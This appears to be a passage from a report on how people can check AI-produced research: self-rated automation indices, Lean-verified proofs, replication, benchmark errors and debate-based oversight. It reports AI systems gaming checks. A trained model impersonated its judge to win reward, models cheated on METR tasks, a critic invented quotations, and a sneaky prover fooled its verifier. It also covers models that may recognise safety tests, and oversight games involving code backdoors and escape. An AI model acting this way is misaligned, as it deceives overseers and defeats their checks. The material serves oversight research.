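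However, the models also differed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed experiments that were both ambitious and hard to anticipate much more often than Anthropic's two models did. The reviewing tools that Kirgis and colleagues used also disagreed about the same drafts. A second model can therefore add something, but these studies describe shared habits and do not measure how often two models get the same question wrong. People would need to know how often that happens on the kinds of questions they want to ask before they could tell how much a second opinion helps.

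A model might also favour its own work. Bansal and colleagues tested this by comparing each model's predictions for its own ideas with other models' predictions for the same ideas, and found no sign of favouritism. Earlier studies found that AI judges rate their own answers more highly, though part of the effect disappears after accounting for the answers' quality. Predicting a score that someone will soon measure may leave less room for favouritism than giving a general opinion.

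### Claude's rating of Claude

Anthropic already publishes an AI system's judgement about the progress of AI research. It claims that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, based on ratings by its own models. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the ratings use a scale of automation from Epoch AI, on which "leads" is a level above "collaborates". Placing a piece of work on the scale is a fuzzy task, because the rater has to decide how much of the work counts as "most" of it and whether a person set the direction of the work or corrected it.

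Simple arithmetic shows how mistakes in rating could affect the index. If Claude really leads a share *p* of the work, and the rater misses a share *m* of that work and wrongly counts a share *f* of the rest as led, the published figure will be

*p* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

In February the published figure was under 1%. If Claude led very little of the work then, *f* must have been about 1% or less, and mistakes at that rate could not have produced the rise to 26%. Some of the rise is therefore probably real. But *f* may have risen too, because a rater is more likely to misjudge work that Claude came close to leading, and there was probably more such work by August. If Claude collaborated closely on 60% of the work in August without leading it, and the rater wrongly counted one-fifth of that as led by Claude, these mistakes alone would add 12 percentage points to the index.

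People could estimate the error by rating a random sample of the work without seeing the model's ratings. They would need samples from both months, since the rate of mistakes may have changed. They would also need access to Anthropic's internal records, which is the main obstacle to an independent version of the index. OpenAI's figures on agent use and human intervention do not measure the same thing.

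*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research and what effect this has. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders start with what they can estimate from public sources, such as the number of researchers a company employs and how it divides its computing power. Companies would have to supply most of the rest, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems make high-stakes decisions. Some of this is commercially sensitive or private, so they suggest that companies could report it confidentially to governments or auditors, who might publish industry-wide totals.

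Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment by METR, an outside evaluator, that covered AI agents inside four leading companies. It found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, because an AI system can lead a task that a person has chosen. A single assessment cannot show whether companies are coming to rely on agents more for these decisions.

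Even a perfectly accurate index would measure only how much of the work AI systems do. To judge its quality, people would need to know how often AI systems' errors get past human review, and Chan and colleagues report that there is little data on this. They propose that companies trace known defects back to the point where a reviewer should have caught them. This would take more effort than any other oversight measure they suggest to companies, and it would miss defects that nobody has found.

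## Proof, replication and measurement

People don't need to trust an AI's judgment of a result they can check themselves. They can check some results without understanding them, as they did with the Lion optimizer. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof line by line. In experimental work, another team can repeat the experiment or test its conclusion on new data. These checks take much less expert attention than reading does, so it matters how much of AI research they cover.

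### How a computer checks a proof

Someone using Lean, the proof checker that Daniel Selsam helped develop, writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, accepts each step only if it follows by fixed logical rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. The kernel checks a proof of a million steps the same way as a proof of ten, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. If the kernel has no bug and accepts the whole proof, the theorem follows from its axioms and definitions.

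OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026, presents ten results that an internal version of the company's Astra model found and then translated into Lean. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of missing steps in a proof, but OpenAI counted no such gaps in its files, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). The manuscript is 249 pages long, but as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) explains, a reader who trusts Lean needs to read only twelve formal statements.

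The reader does have to study those statements carefully, along with the definitions behind them. Suppose someone asks an AI system to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and the system mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. The proof is then trivial, because every even number *n* equals 1 + (*n* − 1), and both parts are odd. Lean would correctly accept this proof, because the theorem is true under that definition, but the theorem isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

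Real mistakes of this kind are harder to see. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the author has declared both to be natural numbers, which cannot be negative, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning unnoticed. Research-level statements also rest on many layers of definitions, and a mistake in any layer can make the theorem easier to prove than the intended one.

### Correct proofs and mistaken claims

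On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a solution, with a Lean proof, to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but the Lean proof does not support the argument that mathematicians would study in the paper to learn why.

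A Lean proof also doesn't show that a result is new. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main result of its ten problems from August for at least a decade. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. A similar mistake had embarrassed the company in October 2025, when one of its managers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions that the keeper of a website of Erdős problems did not know about. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it is poor evidence that AI systems can extend mathematics. Lean proofs of the results would not have exposed the error, because OpenAI was wrong about whether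 the solutions were new.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

On 6 November 2026, the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis formulated in 2008. David Turturean, who led the project, gave the problem to a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model and checked the results. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI*, the system found a complete proof on the third day and later improved it twice. The company published the manuscript and the Lean code, but the work had not yet undergone ordinary peer review.

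The conjecture itself is short. Take a polynomial of degree *d* whose variables each equal 1 or −1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. Let *ε* be its variance over random inputs. The influence of a variable measures how much the polynomial changes, on average, when that variable flips. The conjecture is that some variable has an influence of at least

(*ε* / *d*)^*c*

for a fixed constant *c*, however many variables there are. In other words, if the polynomial varies enough, at least one variable must matter.

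Aaronson wrote that he does not fully understand the proof but considers it correct, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, which relays a TechCrunch report. He mentioned the Lean formalisation and said that leading researchers who saw the proof early had explained the result, so some people seem to have followed it. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, similarly presumed that the proof of one of OpenAI's August results was correct because of its Lean version, before he had digested the argument. He had worked on the problem for a couple of years in graduate school.

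Lean's kernel applies the same fixed rules to every proof, so neither Aaronson nor Yuen was simply deferring to an AI system's judgement. But they could rely on the kernel because they already knew what the theorems meant. The Aaronson–Ambainis result matters because the chance that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" after *T* looks at its input is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. If such a polynomial always has a variable that noticeably affects its value, an ordinary computer can look up that variable, then find the next one, and so closely estimate the quantum algorithm's answer on most inputs. This rules out an exponential quantum advantage on most inputs when speed is measured by the number of looks at the input, but it does not rule out other kinds of quantum speedup. A reader who knew only that the conjecture had been proved could easily misunderstand what followed from it, even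 though the proof was sound.

### The 722 manuscripts

The ten August results were few enough for experts to go through within days. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promises more, but does not give their number.

Outside counts of the proofs verified in Lean differ. Two days after the release, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported that 162 manuscripts, or 22% of the total, had been verified. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reported verification of about 42% of the main results. The two figures may describe nearly the same proofs, since 162 is 44% of 372. Either way, most of the main results had only a written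 proof, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of those could contain errors. The company had already conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs "is hard to establish without expert review".

The first errors came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. A complete Lean proof cannot contain this kind of error, which spread through dependent papers as Bowkis and colleagues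 feared would happen in alignment research.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one was verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, in the proofs that Lean has not checked. Nobody has yet estimated the error rate from a random sample, which would represent the whole collection better than the errors people happened to find.

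These readers were hindered by the volume of work, whose abstracts alone fill about 40 pages, and by poor writing. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. A better-written proof might have been clear to him, so the mathematics is not necessarily beyond people. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". Without a Lean proof or an expert's reading, she could not tell which AI system was wrong.

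Even if Lean had verified every manuscript, people would still not know how often the model succeeds. OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems and published the results the company judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures too. Some of the problems were so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model chose them itself. A model that picks its own problems can look much stronger than one that answers other people's questions, and checking the individual proofs would not reveal who chose the problems.

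Outsiders cannot check a proof they haven't seen. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed a result on another of the million-dollar problems, concerning the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

### Repeating an experiment

People can repeat an experiment without understanding why it works, although experiments have no equivalent of Lean's kernel. Suppose an AI system proposes a thousand training methods every week, none of them any good. If each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement through luck, about 50 will seem to work each week. Repeating those 50 experiments with new random starting points leaves two or three, and repeating them once more leaves about one every eight weeks. A computer can do all of this unattended. Doing so would correct a fault that Jaffe and Sherburn saw in Claude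 Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment.

Repetition does nothing about errors that recur each time. If a bug lets the training program see the test answers, every run will produce the same excellent score. Researchers need a different check for each sort of error:

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors that can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Running the same code again | Invented or misreported results | Lucky random starts, bugs |
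| Using new random starting points | Lucky results | Bugs, leaked test answers |
| Writing new code from the description | Bugs in the original code | A flawed experimental design |
| Testing on fresh data | Memorised or leaked answers | A test that measures the wrong thing |
| Recording a prediction in advance | Explanations fitted to the results afterwards | A false assumption that the prediction doesn't depend on |

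Researchers who preregister a prediction write down what they expect and how they will analyse the data before they see any. Preregistration is the only check in the table aimed at explanations. If supporters of the first account of batch normalisation had preregistered a prediction and run the noise experiment in 2015, they could have learned then that they were probably wrong.

Preregistration is easier to abuse when an AI system does the research, because the system may be able to run the experiment privately, see the result and then "predict" it. To prevent this, someone else would have to hold back the data, or control the computing power, until the prediction was on record. Choosing which predictions to test also takes some understanding, because an AI system could correctly predict a hundred results that would have come out the same whether or not its explanation was true.

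Some results are also hard or impossible to replicate. Few organisations can afford to repeat a large training run, and outsiders cannot repeat work done with an unreleased model. OpenAI said that most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Sutherland points out that nobody can verify such claims about how the model produced the results until OpenAI releases it. Mathematicians can check the proofs without the model, but anyone judging AI progress needs to know how much help the model had.

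### Tests with errors of their own

A benchmark score is the easiest result to check, since a reader only has to compare two numbers. But the benchmark itself has to be right, and two of the best-known ones contained many errors. One was FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

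SWE-bench Verified has models fix problems in real software, then runs tests on the code they write. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems (16% of the benchmark), had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model could therefore have failed many problems despite writing good code, or passed them by remembering the expected solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

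OpenAI audited problems that models often fail. Such an audit is good at detecting tests that reject correct work, but much less likely to detect tests that accept bad work. People tend to investigate surprising failures and have little reason to check a score that rises as they hoped, so tests that are too lenient can last longer than tests that are too strict.

Even with a faultless set of tasks, the scorer has to make judgements. In June 2026, METR gave three values for the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated, and it did not consider the figures robust. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 62.5% if the scorer drops the 20 tasks. None of these rates is obviously correct, because the model might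 have solved some of the 20 tasks honestly if it had tried.

These problems make capability harder to measure, but people can usually work around them. Epoch could correct the answers to its mathematics problems because those problems have right answers. If two benchmarks give conflicting results about how well a model programs, people can try the model on some programming work.

### Why safety is harder to check

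Safety research gets much less from all three methods. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety is harder to measure than capability, partly because AI systems may hide their misbehaviour, and that automation may therefore speed up safety work less. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to measure safety.

Formal proof can help with well-defined parts of the problem, such as showing that a piece of isolation software never opens a forbidden connection. But "this system has no hidden objective" has no accepted formal definition. If an AI system supplied one and proved that its successor satisfied it, people would have to judge whether the definition captured what they meant, as with the false definition of a prime. That would be much harder than spotting a mistake about odd numbers, and mathematicians would not have centuries of agreed usage to compare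 the definition with, as they do for primes.

Replication has a similar weakness. Researchers can repeat a test for scheming a thousand times, but a model that recognises the test may behave well every time. The results would rule out luck but would not show whether the model schemes when it doesn't think it is being tested. New scenarios would help only if the model could not recognise them as tests.

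This imbalance can make a report on AI progress look better supported than it is. Suppose an oracle makes 90 claims about capability and 10 about safety, and people confirm all the capability claims but only two of the safety claims. They have confirmed 92% of the report but only 20% of its safety claims. The oracle's excellent record on capability is also weak evidence for the other eight, since Bansal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy can vary greatly even between similar prediction tasks.

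Gains in capability also raise the standard that safety work has to meet. Proofs, repeated experiments and benchmarks that confirm these gains are therefore evidence that more safety work is needed, but they don't show whether anyone has done it.

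## Debate and decomposition

Many claims, especially about safety, cannot be settled by proofs, repeated experiments or benchmark scores, so somebody has to judge them by weighing an argument. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks the people could not judge unaided. Two such methods, decomposition and debate, start from the observation that a person who cannot judge a long argument can often judge a small part of it.

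### Splitting a question into parts

In decomposition, people or AI systems split a hard question into easier ones, and split those again until a person can answer each in a few minutes. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes two versions. In factored cognition, a person breaks a task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. Iterated amplification automates this process with an AI system that learns to imitate the judgement of a person who has AI help with the parts. The trained system then provides that help for harder questions.

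Answering every part takes a lot of work. If a question splits into ten, and each of those into ten more, for six levels, there are a million questions at the bottom. Answering them at five minutes each would take one person about 42 years of full-time work, and somebody would also have to combine ten answers into one 111,111 times.

### Letting an opponent choose the path

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to avoid most of this work. Two AI systems, called Alice and Bob here, argue about an answer in front of a human judge, and only one of them can win. With the same million questions, a debate could go like this:

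1. Alice gives an answer and ten claims that would together establish it.
2. Bob picks the claim he thinks is false.
3. Alice supports that claim with ten smaller ones, and Bob picks again.
4. After six rounds they reach a claim that a person can check, and the judge decides who is right about it.

If Alice's answer is false, either one of her ten claims is false or the ten do not establish the answer, so a sufficiently able Bob can always find something to attack. If her answer and all her supporting claims are true, she can defend whichever claim he picks. The judge follows only one path out of a million. At each of six levels, she checks whether ten claims would establish the one above them, and then she answers one question at the bottom.

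*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. Alice submits a large change to a program, and Bob claims that one function returns a wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step. Bob disputes a step that calls a library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the company runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

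Irving and colleagues base their debate proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test, since it may be true of some subjects and not others.

The method also depends heavily on Bob's skill. If exactly one of the million claims is false, a critic who picks at random will find it in one debate out of a million. The judge can trust the parts she never saw only if Bob would have found any mistake in them, and she can't learn whether he would from a single debate.

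### What the theory assumes

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge who can only check a finished solution can handle problems like sudoku. With debate, the same judge can settle any question in a much larger class called PSPACE, which contains every question a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needed an extremely long time.

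Counting prime numbers shows how a judge can settle a dispute without checking the whole calculation. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499, and Bob disputes it. Alice has to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. If her two numbers add up to 78,499, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and they continue in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Going up to a trillion would take only about 20 more rounds.

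The proof assumes that both debaters always find the best move, however much computing that takes. It replaces the human judge with a program that makes no mistakes and covers only questions with a definite answer. Irving and colleagues call the proof an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to reach this limit. In their small experiment, an image classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. When two competing agents chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could not show false pixels, whereas debaters who use language can make things up.

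A judge who is nearly always right may still be easy to beat. Suppose she would wrongly reject one in every 10,000 true claims. She would then reject about 100 out of a million, and a dishonest Bob who knows her well can steer the debate to one of them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites Voudouris and others (2026) as having shown that a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win.

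### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano found a different problem when they tried debate with people in all the roles. In *Debate update* (also available as audio in BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*), they report that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They had no fix, and they suggest that the problem may limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

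For example, a computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number is not prime, even if no known method can find its divisors. Suppose Alice falsely claims that such a number is prime. To support this, she splits the range of possible divisors into ten parts and claims that each part contains no divisor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but he can only guess which. He could still win by showing the judge the quick test, but many research claims have no such test.

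The judge sees Bob object to the argument without being able to point to an error. She would see the same thing if the argument were sound and Bob were stubborn. If she sides with Alice in such cases, false arguments win whenever they are complicated enough, but if she sides with Bob, long correct arguments lose.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest side can win with a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent with vastly more, but the honest side has to write out its whole argument in a form that people could check. In the code example, Alice would have to document every part of the program thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the argument that a person could judge may be too long for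 even an AI system to produce, although a version that another AI system could judge is short.

The 2025 paper's prover–estimator debate keeps the short path but changes who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, again breaks her answer into claims, and Bob, the estimator, only gives a probability for each. Alice must then pick one probability and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the argument contains a flaw that neither can locate, Bob can give low probabilities and Alice cannot show that any one of them is unreasonable, so she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this with not much more computation than Alice.

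Some correct arguments also lose. If an argument depends on 100 independent steps all being right, and each step is 99.9% likely to be right, the whole argument has about a 90% chance of being right. If each step is 99% likely to be right, that chance falls to 37%. Bob can therefore defeat the argument by lowering each estimate by less than one percentage point, a change too small for anyone to dispute with confidence. The protocol accepts only stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts make little difference to the conclusion. That seems a reasonable requirement when people supply the probabilities, and its errors are the safer kind, because it rejects good research instead of accepting bad research. But if the only available argument for a system's safety is unstable, the debate cannot confirm that the system is safe.

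The first version of this paper also had an error in its main theorem, because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the current authors found and corrected the error. So the mathematics of checking arguments is itself hard to check, though other experts managed to do so in this case.

### Why the early experiments disagreed

Researchers first tested natural-language debate on reading comprehension questions about short stories. Parrish and others (2022) found that short debates between people did not make judges more accurate, but Michael and others (2023) found that debates did help. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, describe the differences between the two studies. Judges in the earlier study could look at the story for a limited time, while those in the later one could not read it but could question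 the debaters and decide when to end the debate.

Khan and others (2024) reported gains with AI debaters, again with the text hidden from the judge. When Kenton and others (2024) tested tasks in which nothing was hidden, debate did not consistently beat the judge answering alone. Much of the early benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge had not seen.

That would still be useful to someone overseeing AI research, because an expert with 700 manuscripts and one afternoon is in much the same position as a judge who cannot read the story. But if the research is too difficult rather than too long, the expert has the evidence and can't tell what it means, so the experiments that hid nothing from the judge are the better guide.

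The experiments also differ from the theory in what the judge does. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* explains that its judges evaluated a whole transcript rather than ruling on a single contested step. This makes a debate less fragile, but some questions then take an extreme amount of work to settle, and others may be impossible. The more recent debate experiments also show the judge the full exchange. They test whether criticism helps a judge, but provide little evidence about whether checking one path through an argument can replace checking a million.

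### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had stronger AI models answer programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and weaker models judge whether the answers were correct. The judge could see the whole problem and answer. In one condition, which researchers call consultancy, the stronger model defended its answer. In the other, a critic (a second copy of the stronger model) could agree or disagree with the answer. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's F1 score, a measure that counts mistakes on correct and incorrect answers equally.

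| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the answers much less often once a critic had spoken, and summarised its opinion without testing it. In the other three pairs, the critic knew more than the judge and the judge tested what it said. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions plausibly matter. This is worrying for people who oversee AI research, because a busy reviewer who cannot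 follow an argument is also likely to rely on a critic's opinion without testing it.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. One independent criticism provided nearly all the benefit, which suggests that back-and-forth argument matters less than the theory implies, at least on problems that a single counterexample can settle. Using another method, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting the critic's most persuasive criticisms helped little more.

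### Training a model to win debates

Debate was originally meant to train AI systems, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Training is a harder test than a single debate because a model gets many thousands of chances to discover which mistakes its judge makes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They knew the correct answers but kept them out of the training, so they could measure how often the judge was fooled.

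Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge by writing comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge. It did this about 90% of the time before training was a third complete, and almost always by the 60% mark. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse.

With a critic, the judge stayed roughly as accurate for much longer, and the model kept its gains. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The stability is more valuable than the modest gain of two percentage points, because on a task with no known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

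These gains depended on restricting the critic. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often bluffed and invented quotations, and the judge believed it. Letting the first model reply partly made up for this, so rebuttals may matter more when the judge is weak. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and methods, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules stop them.

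In a further experiment, they used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to recognise which solutions were correct, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge of the right verdict. An oracle might likewise know that safety research has gone wrong but be unable to persuade the people who asked.

### People as judges

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as past efforts to build supersonic aircraft, and participants chose between a true and a false statement. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken view of the subject. People who judged debates alone were right 41.3% of the time beforehand and 57.6% afterwards. Participants did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

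The 16-point increase is substantial, but debate mainly undid people's mistaken starting views and left them only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase was smaller, from 50.6% to 58.4%, and could easily be luck.

Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people voted and their votes were weighted, but AI judges did not improve significantly with voting or discussion. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, suggests why. Its best jury of three scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single judge, because the top models made mostly the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar judges, outnumbered members gave up their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The pattern reversed in more varied panels.

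People can also fall for rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI-written debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a misleading first impression, without changing the evidence in the story. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% range 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was right or wrong.

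The study does not show which tricks work, since no single kind had a significant effect. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, which probably makes the effect larger than if the same tricks were used carelessly. But training a debater to win also keeps whatever works, so the selected examples may be the relevant ones. If honest and dishonest debaters used such tricks equally well, the effects might cancel out, but the tricks still wouldn't help the judge.

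### The gap between judge and expert

Most of these experiments used judges that were somewhat weaker than the debaters. To estimate what happens as the difference grows, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or correctly judge other models. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which the chance that a player with rating *G* beats one with rating *H* is

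1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) / 400)).

A player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to win about one game in eleven. The models' ratings came from a website where people compare their answers. Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating these general ratings to skill at each game, then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap. They allowed oversight to happen in several smaller steps, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one, where that improved the odds.

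| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side with the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's much higher success rate is not really comparable with the others, because a judge who picks a side at random succeeds 50% of the time, while random play in the other games almost never succeeds. At this gap, listening to the debate would raise the judge's success rate by less than two percentage points above chance. Success rates in all four games fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

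These are projections from simple games, and the models were told to be adversarial rather than trained to be. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better at judging debates, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Developing good judges may therefore be worthwhile even if debaters keep improving.

These results fit only partly with those of Elasky and colleagues. A judge needs a critic who knows more than the judge does, but the debater on the wrong side is usually just as capable as the critic. If the gap in knowledge is too large, the judge can't check what either of them says. Nobody has measured how large a gap is too large for human experts judging AI research.

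### Solutions written for a weaker checker

Another approach is to train the expert to write work that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They trained a larger "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect ones that fooled it. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the cycle. The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate.

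People with limited time also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, but worse at checking the sneaky prover's. Training a prover to write for a small checker can therefore make honest work easier to follow, but a reader who does not know which prover wrote a solution cannot take its clarity as a sign that it is right.

Writing for a weaker reader can also reduce accuracy. When Kenton and colleagues told their model to set out its mathematics in short numbered steps, without adding a critic, its accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. They suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. Telling a model to use a format is cruder than training it with a verifier, so any loss of accuracy from that training may be different.

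Some loss of accuracy can be worth accepting for greater legibility. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and reviewers catch half of its errors, while a more legible model is right 85% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its errors. The first leaves 5 undetected errors in every 100 answers, and the second leaves 3. For a safety decision the second model is better, although a company that mainly wanted correct answers might prefer the first.

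### Judging a body of safety research

Suppose an AI system claims that a body of research shows its successor is not scheming, and people use debate to test the claim. Some disputes would be easy to break into questions the judge can check. If Bob says that a file's name gave away the purpose of a test, the judge can look at the file. But Bowkis and colleagues give an example of a question that does not get much easier when the dispute is broken down. Researchers often study scheming in models they have deliberately trained to misbehave, and the judge may have to decide how much she can learn about the successor from such an experiment. If she misjudges this, an assessment that cites the experiment can be badly wrong.

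Debate and the other established methods assume that one person can give a clear, correct answer to each part, but experts disagree on questions like this. Decomposition is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues say how often that is true in alignment research is an open question.

Good answers to every part of a question may not determine the answer to the whole. Suppose an argument needs ten claims to be true, and the judge correctly gives each a probability of 95%. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is about 60%. If they are either all true or all false, as they might be if they depend on one assumption, it is 95%. If no two can both be false, it is 50%. Even after judging a separate debate on each claim perfectly, the judge could not tell which figure is right. The tree in the original theory avoids this difficulty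 because its claims are either true or false and support each other by deduction.

A critic could raise the connections between papers in the debate. If ten favourable papers all assume the same theory of how AI assistants behave, the critic can point this out, and a judge can confirm it by looking at the papers. This would improve on an assessment that didn't mention the assumption, but the judge would still have to estimate how likely the theory is to be false.

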